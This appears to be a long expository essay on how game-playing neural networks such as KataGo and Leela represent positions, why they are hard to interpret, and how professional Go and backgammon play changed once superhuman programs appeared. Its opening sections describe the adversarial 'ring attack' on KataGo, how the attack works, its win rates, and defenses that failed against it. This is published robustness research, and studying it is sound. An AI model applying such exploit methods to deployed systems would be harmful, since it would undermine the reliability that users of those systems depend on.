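The best evidence against a sound internal model comes from Go played under its normal rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

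The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually prevent this, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

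The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, even though that version had a rule to stop it from passing too early, a weakness that an earlier attack had exploited. Against KataGo without this rule, the attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

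Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the method against several Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Pelrine had in effect learned a small, human-readable model of KataGo, a rule that predicts the mistake it will make in one type of position.

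Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They compared a position containing a complete ring with a version in which changing one stone broke the ring. The activations differed little in layer 25 but strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against such positions changed the same channels. The researchers did not test whether altering these channels improved KataGo's judgment, so they found a likely location for the error but did not identify the faulty calculation.

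Wu has proposed what that calculation might be. In Go, a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both. Suppose each stone in the network's representation passes the number of eyes counted so far to the next stone. The count stops at the right total in a chain with two ends, but in a ring it can come around again, so the network counts one eye twice and treats the group as permanently safe. The same could happen with liberties. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he estimated that this kind of simple method would work in over 99.9% of cases, so training would be unlikely to replace it. He was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input, according to Du, so the error more likely concerns eyes.

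### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that start with such rings already on the board. This soon protected it against the original attacker, but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of this defense and two others. The table shows how often attackers that exploit rings beat each version.

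| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
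| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The December 2023 version did better with more search. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the attacker won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on that version that involves no ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

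For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in turn, but after nine rounds it still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, even with deep search. The attackers varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one to the next.

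The third defense tested Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points, are prone to this error. The researchers trained a transformer, which can link distant points directly, to play Go. With enough search it reached roughly the level of top professionals, but it was still vulnerable to rings. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

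This rules out convolution as the sole cause, but the other half of Wu's explanation, that training contains too few rings to correct the shortcut, could still be right. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to threaten or defend a ring. It appears that no one has since published a defense that withstands newly trained attackers.

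### How much do these failures prove?

Human players have blind spots too, as the reactions to move 37 showed. The attackers could also train for months against a program that never changed, and test it as often as they liked. Nobody has been able to do that with a professional. A professional studied this way might well have unnoticed weaknesses too.

People and programs differ mainly in how they correct the mistake. According to Tseng and colleagues, it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo saw many examples and learned to handle those, but not new variants. The novice learns that a ring of stones can die like any other group, but KataGo's training did not reliably produce an equivalent of that rule. This is strong evidence that KataGo uses a shortcut to judge whether groups are safe, but weaker evidence about the rest of its play.

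More search helps but does not remove the problem. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full chess program solves the forgotten puzzles, because playing out the sacrifice reveals the win. But in the ring attack, the value network can misjudge the positions at the end of a line until the capture is very close, so a search that stops earlier averages many evaluations with the same error.

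The evidence for look-ahead and the most serious evidence against a sound model come from different games and different networks. Leela Chess Zero is a transformer with separate activations for each square, and the puzzles used to test it usually depend on a few forcing moves. KataGo's network is convolutional, and whether a large group lives can depend on stones all over the board. So neither the look-ahead found in Leela nor the ring attack establishes whether KataGo looks ahead. The Go transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained would be a natural choice for repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments, but nobody appears to have done so.

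This question matters less for poker, because DeepStack computes the consequences of bets outside its networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that CFR, DeepStack's solving method, might also produce Go programs that are harder to exploit, though it is difficult to apply to a game as large as Go. DeepStack passed the local best response test, but that test does not learn from repeated play, unlike the attackers in Go.

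## Why are the representations hard to interpret?

Du needed a study to find out how Leela Zero judges ladders, and it covers only a small part of the network. Part of the difficulty comes from how networks store information, and better tools can reduce it. The rest comes from the games themselves and would remain even if every unit in the network had a label.

### Training does not reward readability

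AlphaGo Zero's training does not reward the network for arranging information so that a person can follow it. Suppose one layer of a Go network has an activation c for a possible cut and an activation l for a possible ladder, and the next layer needs 3c + l. Another network could store s = c + l and d = c − l instead, and compute the same number as 2s + d. The two networks would play identically, so training would not favor the readable one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that, more generally, a layer's activations can be changed by an invertible linear transformation without affecting what the network does, as long as the next weights include the reverse transformation.

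The non-linear function in each unit limits this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately and so affects s and d differently from c and l. This may be why single units sometimes match a recognizable feature. For example, some units in image-recognition networks respond only to curves, though Elhage and colleagues report that such units seem rare in large language models.

Training may also produce unreadable representations simply because they outnumber readable ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small network with 16 units in its first layer that had to learn eight logical clauses. It had enough units to give each clause its own, but after training the clauses shared units. The paper's explanation is that far more of the possible solutions involve sharing, so training is more likely to end up at one of them.

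Go programs also choose moves without regard to whether people can understand them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a mathematician and a Go expert from the Japan Go Association, observe in *The Game Is Not over Yet* (2020) that near the end of a game, programs suggest moves that don't change the score. Such a move may have no purpose for a student to find.

### Many concepts in few units

A network can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition from two properties that people often confuse with it: polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to several unrelated concepts, and distributed representation, in which one concept is spread over several units. Superposition usually involves both, but either can occur without it, as in the network with eight clauses and 16 units.

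Suppose a network has only two units to represent three Go concepts. Each concept can have its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for a cut, (−0.5, 0.87) for a ladder and (−0.5, −0.87) for a ko. When a concept is present, its two numbers are added to the units' activations. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the concept's corresponding number and adds the results.

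| Present on the board | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for cut | Reading for ladder | Reading for ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ladder | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cut and ladder | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cut, ladder and ko | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as layers in many networks do, it recovers a single concept perfectly. When two concepts are present, both readings are half as strong as they should be. When all three are present, the activations cancel out, as if the board contained none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. A person who looked only at unit 2 would see it respond to ladders and, in the opposite direction, to kos, although the two have little in common.

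Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. If the features occur independently, two or more are present together in 26% of cases at 80% absence but only 8% at 90%, so there is much less interference. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

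The conditions for superposition plausibly hold in Go, since most positions contain no ladder and no ko, and a layer of Leela Zero has only 256 activations for each point on the board. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their result generalizes to real networks. Proving superposition requires finding more features than units, and nobody appears to have done that for a Go network. Du's evidence is mixed. One channel of Leela Zero was mainly responsible for detecting ladder breakers, but activations in the third row from the bottom affected both the moves there and the decision to pass.

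DeepStack's networks may keep only the most useful combinations of hands instead of overlapping many features. They compress 2,001 inputs into layers of 500 units, and a poker range usually gives some probability to many clusters of hands at once. The small networks in the toy model dropped features when many were active together. Applying that result to DeepStack is a guess, because nobody has examined its networks.

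Superposition is a problem for someone who examines the units one by one without knowing what to look for. It is not much of a problem for a probe, which can weigh all the activations together to find a direction that matches no single unit. Researchers have tried to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, found features in Leela Chess Zero that seemed to track rook threats and the safety of pieces, but also some so specific that they resembled entries in a lookup table.

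### Stones that matter only together

A player who knew every feature in a Go network would still have to account for how stones depend on each other. Two stones that are each worth little alone may together make an eye that saves a group. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to measure such effects in KataGo's value network and use them to teach people.

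They remove some of the stones from a position and ask the network to evaluate what is left. Let v(T) be White's advantage when only the stones in the set T remain, expressed as the log odds of a White win. The interaction of a set of stones S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of stones in S. Take two stones a and b, with v(none) = 0, v(a) = 0.2, v(b) = 0.1 and v(a and b) = 0.9. Their interaction is

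I(a, b) = 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6.

The individual effects and the interaction add up to the network's evaluation, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9, so two thirds of the advantage comes from the interaction between the two stones.

This formula describes stones that are needed together, but sometimes either of two stones is enough. If one ladder breaker is worth 0.5 and a second adds nothing, the formula gives 0.5 for each stone and −0.5 for the pair. These values add up correctly, but they are an odd way to represent the fact that either breaker is enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second type of interaction, which takes effect if any stone in the set is present, and fitted both types together to minimize the total size of the effects.

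The calculation requires evaluating every subset of the stones. Ten stones have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, 20 have more than a million, and 100 have about 10^30. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyzed ten stones at a time, five of each color, and left the other stones on the board as a fixed background. Their method can't show how a stone outside the chosen ten interacts with those inside, even if that stone decides the fight.

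In one study, 80–85% of the interactions among stones had a negligible effect. The rest were still hard to use because most involved many stones. A three-stone pattern might recur in another game, but an eight-stone pattern was likely to be specific to a single position.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this complexity to their own procedure. Removing stones at random often leaves one side with far more stones than the other, which is rare in real games, and the network's evaluation levels off in such positions. Suppose one stone is worth 1, any two are worth 2, and a third adds nothing. The formula then gives the three stones an interaction of 2 − 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 0 = −1, even if they form no meaningful shape. When the researchers corrected for the imbalance, interactions involving many stones became much weaker, and over 90% of all interactions had only small effects.

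That still left 100 to 250 interactions for ten stones in one position. Zhou and colleagues considered this too many to teach, so they looked for smaller groups of stones that appeared in many interactions. They assigned each group a share of the effect of every interaction that contained it, in proportion to the group's size. For example, a group of three stones received three fifths of the effect of a five-stone interaction.

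Professional players helped pick 50 of these groups of stones and tried to make sense of their scores. Some scores fitted what players already believed. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a white shape lowered White's score, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other scores baffled them. One group of four stones was worth 1.34 to White, but swapping one of its stones for another changed the score to −1.71, which favors Black. In another position, a black stone was nearly useless according to the network's scores, but the players considered it valuable.

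The baffling patterns could be discoveries, mistakes by KataGo, or products of evaluating boards with half the stones removed, and the study provides no way to determine which. The professionals were also among its authors, and nobody tested whether players who learned the patterns then played better, as Michie's standard would require. For any function, the complete set of interactions adds up to the function's output, so the close match between the interactions and the network's output doesn't show that KataGo uses such patterns to evaluate a board. The finding that relatively few interactions matter is more informative, although the fitting procedure was designed to favor that outcome.

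Other evidence suggests that Go itself creates many of these dependencies. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) place an extra stone at a random empty point and record how KataGo's predicted ownership changes for each group of stones and each contested area. They repeat this many times and link the groups and areas whose predictions shift together. They then use these links to compute a number that is high when one move can affect several groups and areas at once.

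The number rises in the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and falls as groups become settled. For most of the game it is highest when the players choose legal moves at random, so the dependencies don't arise only from the plans of strong players. The measure relies on KataGo's predictions and could reflect peculiarities of that program, but Cerioli and colleagues checked those predictions against Leela Zero's. Their formula also gives less weight to links between distant areas, so the measure is a poor guide to how often a stone in one corner decides a fight in the opposite one.

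### Distinctions without a name

In their study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that a person writes to calculate something from the chess position, such as whether a player has both bishops. Probing can therefore show whether a network represents a concept somebody has already thought of. If the network also separates positions in a way no player has described, researchers have no labels to train a probe on.

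Networks could easily contain distinctions that players don't make. A player might call ten opening positions "thick", meaning that the stones there are strong and exert influence, while the network gives each a slightly different value because of stones elsewhere. Such an adjustment is useful in training if it improves the prediction of the winner, whether or not it has a name. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to define a feature as something people can understand because a network might find an important property before any human does.

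Players communicate well with vague words. Tomlin and colleagues point out that "hane", for example, can mean any move that goes around the opponent's stones. A pupil can guess what a teacher means by such a word because both have seen many of the same shapes. Nobody has that kind of shared experience to help them interpret a network's activations.

It is hard to get direct evidence that a Go network has learned distinctions that players have no name for. Such a distinction can also be wrong, as KataGo's treatment of circular groups was. To show that a network has learned something new and correct about the game, researchers have to check that acting on it improves play, as some have tried to do with concepts from a chess network.

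### The search behind a move

Even a full explanation of KataGo's value network would leave out the search. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied which stones work together with a new move in ELF OpenGo's value network. They trained smaller networks to imitate it using only parts of the board, either 13 by 13 or 10 by 10 points. They acknowledge that the program's strength depends greatly on its policy network and search, which their method leaves out. Zhou and colleagues also explain only the value network.

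How well a person can summarize a search depends on the position. If Black's move threatens to capture a group and White has only one reply at each turn, a player can prove that the move works by showing a single line. But if White has three reasonable replies at each of five turns, Black needs an answer in 3^5 = 243 lines. A teacher can shorten the explanation when most of the replies fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of liberties. When the replies fail for different reasons, any short explanation omits some of them.

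In quiet positions, a program may prefer a move because of many small differences between the final evaluations, rather than because of any single line of play. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say that a program's output helps most when a person could have had the same idea and missed only a key move later in the sequence. They think the program more often chooses a move because it judges the whole board better. A strong player may then find that all their own moves were good and the program's were just slightly better, without learning anything they could use in the next game.

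The reasons for a move can also change as the search continues. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observed that the program often found a better move after millions of visits, long after it had seemed to settle on another. Restarting the search could also change the recommendation. An explanation of the program's choice after a thousand visits may therefore no longer apply after a million.

Methods that examine one position at a time miss information spread across the many positions in a program's search. Poupart tried to address this in chess by comparing a network's activations after moves from a good line of play with those after moves from a worse one. This may reveal what distinguishes two plans, but two lines are a small sample of the lines a program searches.

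### Opaque programs without neural networks

Deep Blue shows that knowing what every term in a weighted sum means can be of little help in interpreting the sum. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, reports that the program had 8,150 weights, which IBM's team adjusted by hand with advice from grandmasters. Typical chess programs of this kind count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and add terms for other factors such as king safety.

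Every feature in Deep Blue's evaluation was named, and none were in superposition. The terms also didn't interact in Zhou and colleagues' sense, because changing one of them always had the same effect on the total. Yet according to Epstein, the evaluation could have explained a move only through a list of all 8,000 weights and features, perhaps with some lower-scoring alternatives. Deep Blue also applied this sum to positions several moves ahead, so even the list would have described a position that was not yet on the board.

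Bonanza, a program for shogi (Japanese chess), also evaluated positions with a weighted sum rather than a neural network, but its sum had 50 million terms, most of them for particular arrangements of three pieces. Its developer, Kunihito Hoki, could not set so many weights by hand, so he fitted them to 50,000 professional games. Each term has an exact meaning, such as a king, a rook and a pawn on three given squares, but that doesn't make the whole sum readable. Igami notes that Yoshiharu Habu, the strongest shogi player of recent times, says he does not understand some shogi programs' evaluation functions.

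Tables of perfect play have no weights. The checkers program Chinook used a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and its developers eventually proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Epstein writes that Chinook had all the information it needed to play perfectly but could output only "there's a better move" when a player asked about an alternative. Thompson's chess tables and Libratus's poker blueprint had the same limitation.

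### Experts who can't explain either

Michie and Hayes-Michie found that experts mostly could not state their own rules. Go players have the same difficulty, and according to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, they often say "it felt right" instead of giving an explanation. On this view, it would be unfair to demand an explanation from a network when human experts mostly cannot give one.

The history of Go programming gives this objection considerable support. GnuGo, the most developed program that relied on human expertise, chose moves with the help of a database of patterns that people could read and edit. When it made a tactical mistake, its programmers could add a pattern to correct it. But the patterns began to interact unpredictably, and new ones sometimes made the program weaker. Experts could state many sensible rules, but together the rules did not reproduce the experts' skill.

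Still, experts manage to teach. According to Epstein, the top young Go students in Japan attend boarding schools where the whole curriculum is Go, and they often become professionals by age 12. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen fear that strong programs will put many Go teachers out of work, even though teachers can explain why a move is good or bad and the programs can't.

This reply is convincing, but students at such schools also play and study constantly, so their progress doesn't show how much they learned from explanations. A teacher who calls a group "heavy", meaning that it is too large to give up and too weak to ignore, explains only part of a model, and the pupil has to learn from many games when the word applies. The teacher also chooses what the pupil should look at, based on the pupil's mistakes, and can answer questions about other moves. But human teachers can explain a program's move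 only as far as they understand it themselves, which limits how much they can help with superhuman play.

### What better tools could change

Superposition is a way of storing information, so a good enough method could in principle separate the features without changing how the network plays. Developers could also reward readability in training, though this might make the program weaker. If a tool found a distinction that had no name, players could study examples and name it, as they did with ladders and eyes. This would work only if the distinction were simple enough for a person to recognize on the board.

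Tools can do less about how stones depend on each other and how many lines matter. They could remove artifacts such as those Zhou and colleagues found, and when only a few interactions or variations decide a position, they could pick those out. But if a position's value is the balance of 200 small effects, an accurate tool will show 200 small effects. Poker has the same problem, because a correct strategy has to mix its actions at particular frequencies.

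Nobody knows how far Go knowledge can be compressed. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen imagine a perfect program called OmegaGo to show why the answer isn't obvious. One version stores the best move for each of the roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Another is only a few lines long and finds the best move by searching every possible continuation, which would take impossibly long. The second version is exact and readable, but no person could use it to choose a move, so a useful model has to be quick enough to apply as well as short enough to learn.

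Finding the winner of an arbitrary Go position is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size. This makes a quick general rule for perfect play very unlikely. It does not rule out a readable account of very good play, because the result concerns arbitrary positions on boards of any size, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suggest that a perfect player starting from an empty board might avoid the hard positions.

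## What have people learned from the programs without explanations?

KataGo can rank the moves in a Go position, but players have to work out the reasons themselves. More than twenty years before AlphaGo, backgammon players tested whether people can learn from a program that can't explain its play.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around a board of 24 points. A player who lands on a point with a single opposing checker hits it and sends it back to the start. Gerald Tesauro developed the backgammon program TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It used a small neural network to estimate the chance of each possible result from a position. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and by 1993 it played almost as well as the best humans.

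Experts at the time thought that a player who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 should use the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent might hit that checker, but otherwise the player could add a second one on the next turn and hold a valuable point. TD-Gammon preferred to use the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers, which was safer. Tournament players tried this and did well. Within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournament play, though it returned for the 2-1 in 2006.

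These players hardly needed an explanation, because they already knew what slotting risked and what it could gain, and lacked only an accurate estimate of which mattered more. The expert Kit Woolsey thought that TD-Gammon weighed risk against safety better than he or any other human did. Bill Robertie, a leading player, also interpreted the program's play for others in a book about his games against it. And the same opening rolls come up much more often than Go positions repeat, so anyone could memorize how to play them.

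### Copying, judging and understanding

A Go player can learn from a program in several ways. Suppose KataGo recommends invading a corner much earlier than players used to. A player who copies the move will play it whenever the same corner shape appears. A player whose judgment has improved will also notice when an early invasion is good in an unfamiliar position, perhaps without being able to say why. A player who has grasped a principle could explain that the invasion works because the opponent's outside stones have nothing to attack, and could apply that idea on the side of the board too.

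Copying a program's moves helps a player only when familiar positions come up again, while better judgment should also help in new ones. But good moves in new positions don't prove that the player has grasped a principle. To find out, someone would have to ask the player to state the principle, or test the player on positions that share it and little else.

### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

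Go is well suited to studying this because complete records exist of many thousands of professional games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, KataGo chose its own move, and the researchers calculated

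quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo estimates a win rate of 52% after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available to the public.

Game results couldn't have shown this. When two professionals play each other, one of them loses, however much both have improved.

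In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an update to the program Leela gave the public its first program stronger than any professional. Before the update, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterward, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, or about 30%. Players also made a third fewer errors, defined as moves that lower their chance of winning by at least ten points.

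Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the improvement adds up to about 11 percentage points per game. But two human players don't continue the game as Leela Zero would, so an advantage of that size can easily disappear in a later fight.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players did. Their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5% after 2016. Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves accounted for only about 19% of the younger players' gain in winning chances. Skill mattered less than age, with move quality improving by up to 49% among the weakest professionals and up to 45% among the top tenth.

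The improvement was mostly in the opening. The younger players' additional gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. A player makes half of these moves, so the gain totals about 3.0 points over the first 30 moves and 4.5 over the first 180. The difference of 1.5 points is spread over the player's other 75 moves, which is roughly 0.02 points per move, or about a tenth of the gain per move in the opening.

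*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found a similar pattern in 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Their play improved in the first 50 moves of the game, but not noticeably between moves 51 and 140, even though professionals fall furthest short of the program in the middle of the game.

If players had learned broad principles from the programs, their middle game should have improved too. That it didn't is a reason to doubt they learned such principles, but not a conclusive one. Middle-game fights require players to read out long sequences of moves, and a player who understands the right principles can still lose a fight by overlooking one of the opponent's moves.

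### Did players just memorize openings?

Players copied some of the programs' moves. After February 2017, professionals chose Leela Zero's top move in the opening much more often. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that players study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero preferred, which have become the norm in top competitions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans and a program choose the same move. But this agreement had already been growing over 300 years of recorded games, so players must have found some of the program's moves without its help.

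Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain all of the improvement in the quality of play. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still improved similarly after 2016. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database, so players could not have memorized the whole position. Yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

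These tests make it unlikely that players recited whole openings, but they are less convincing evidence that players didn't memorize shorter sequences. Even at move 30, the position on the whole board can be new while one corner follows a sequence that both players have memorized. Programs also show the best reply to a bad move, so players can memorize those replies too. And a player who remembers the program's second choice will make a better move that doesn't count as matching the program.

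Players' judgment has probably still improved somewhat, because they have to decide which memorized sequence suits the rest of the board. The studies can't show how much of the gain comes from such decisions.

### Other possible causes

Stronger new players alone can't account for the improvement, because Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used statistical models that compare players with themselves over time.

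The quality of the same players' moves rose by only 0.007 points per quarter in 2015 and 2016, and about 17 times as fast after February 2017. This makes it less likely that they would have improved as much anyway, through better training or more games. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, so more practice against a computer was evidently not enough. Players in China and Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was much greater, improved more than players in Japan, although the three countries' players may differ in other ways.

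The best comparison comes from South Korea, where men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military. Players in the military could compete at most once a month and had little access to Go programs. In their 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve after open-source programs appeared. Compared with them, players outside the military reduced their average loss per move by 0.28 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

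Soldiers also have less time to practice, so the researchers checked players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Military service made no significant difference to their moves. *Computers and chess masters*, which reviews this research, takes the army comparison as evidence that AI caused the improvement. The comparison does seem to show that access to the programs helped, but it doesn't show what players learned from them.

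Cheating could also make humans look better, particularly once tournaments moved online in 2020. A 13-year-old professional admitted using a program in a match that September, and her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. But professional play had improved before 2020, and Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used programs to grade people who had studied with the same or similar programs. A player who adopted one of Leela Zero's mistakes would appear to have improved. The grades do have some connection with winning, since the winners' moves in the Korean games lost an average of 3.43 points and the losers' moves 3.88. The programs are also much stronger than any human, so most of the measured improvement is probably real. The ring attack on KataGo shows that their evaluations are not always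 reliable, but the positions it relies on are rare in professional play.

### New moves and fewer openings

Professionals also began to try new moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody in their database had played before. They compared the quality of these new moves with that of all other moves among the first 60 of the game. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with other moves played before superhuman programs arrived set to zero.

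| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, new moves were usually worse than known ones, but afterward they were almost as good. This fits the idea that programs encouraged players to experiment and helped them choose better experiments, though it doesn't show that novelty caused the improvement. The researchers checked whether players were only repeating the programs' inventions by adding 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the earlier records. Novelty still rose. But a program can generate far more games than that, so professionals may have taken other new moves from programs they studied privately.

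After strong programs became available, professionals also changed which opening patterns they used, and their moves became less diverse. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) report this in *The dual edges of AI*. They examined nearly 70,000 games by more than 1,700 professionals, treating the first eight moves as a pattern.

Openings can become less varied even while new moves appear early in games, because players may agree about how to start and still think for themselves afterward. Suppose 100 games once began with 20 different eight-move openings, each used in five games. Now suppose all 100 games begin with one of only five openings, but each game has a new move at move nine.

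*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzes 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. New openings multiplied in the early twentieth century, and many died out during the Cold War. By comparison, AI caused only a modest and short-lived change in openings. The diversity of openings has fallen recently, but programs may not be the only cause, because professionals have also gone from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Beheim measures openings by their first two moves, so the analysis would miss changes that programs caused a few moves later.

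He also shows that players followed authorities before they had programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized the eighth move of a popular opening. Professionals soon stopped playing the move, even though it had a respectable record of wins. Players may now accept programs' evaluations about as readily as they used to accept those of top players.

Programs may also have changed the kind of position that professionals are willing to play. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly groups and contested areas depend on each other in major tournament games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Modern professionals therefore leave more conflicts unresolved at the same time, as programs do. Greater skill alone doesn't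 explain the change, because higher-ranked players score lower on this measure than lower-ranked ones.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI and note that it began around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. AlphaGo can't have started a trend that was under way eight years earlier. Professionals also seem unlikely to have changed their style because of programs they could easily beat, and Crazy Stone's 2015 release did not improve their opening moves. Something else, such as a different mix of players in the major tournaments, may have started the change, and AlphaGo may have added to it later. The exact timing is uncertain because there are only about 150 games for each four-year period.

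Professionals seem to have learned to enter complicated positions, as the programs do, but not to handle them as well as a program can. In balanced positions, human errors become steadily more frequent through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates stay low.

### Overbets and solvers in poker

The overbet, a bet larger than the pot, is the clearest candidate for a lesson from a poker program. Libratus used overbets aggressively in its 2017 match, when they were not part of top-level play, according to Dharna and colleagues. Professionals now use them regularly. But the evidence that they learned this from Libratus is weak, because it depends mostly on timing and on what players say. Solvers were already on sale before the match, and they also recommend overbets in some situations.

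Improvement would also be harder to measure in poker than in Go. A Go record contains everything the players could see, but a poker record often omits the cards of a player who folded. Even when the cards are known, researchers can learn little from one bluff about whether a player bluffs at the right frequency.

Poker players can at least work out why a large bet might be good. In the earlier bluffing example, with 40 unbeatable hands, 60 worthless ones and a pot of 100 chips, a bet of 100 allowed 20 bluffs. A bet of 200 allows a bluffing share of 200 / (100 + 400) = 40%, or about 27 weak hands. Since the opponent gains nothing by calling, each of these bets is worth the whole pot on average. The player's average result over all 100 hands is therefore:

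| Bet size | Hands bet | Average result in chips |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | About 67 | About 67 |

The larger bet earns more because it lets the player bluff more often. The example also shows that betting large should fail when the opponent sometimes holds a hand that beats the player's strong ones, because a large bet loses more chips to that hand. Someone who has only noticed that Libratus made big bets won't know this, and may overbet in the wrong situations.

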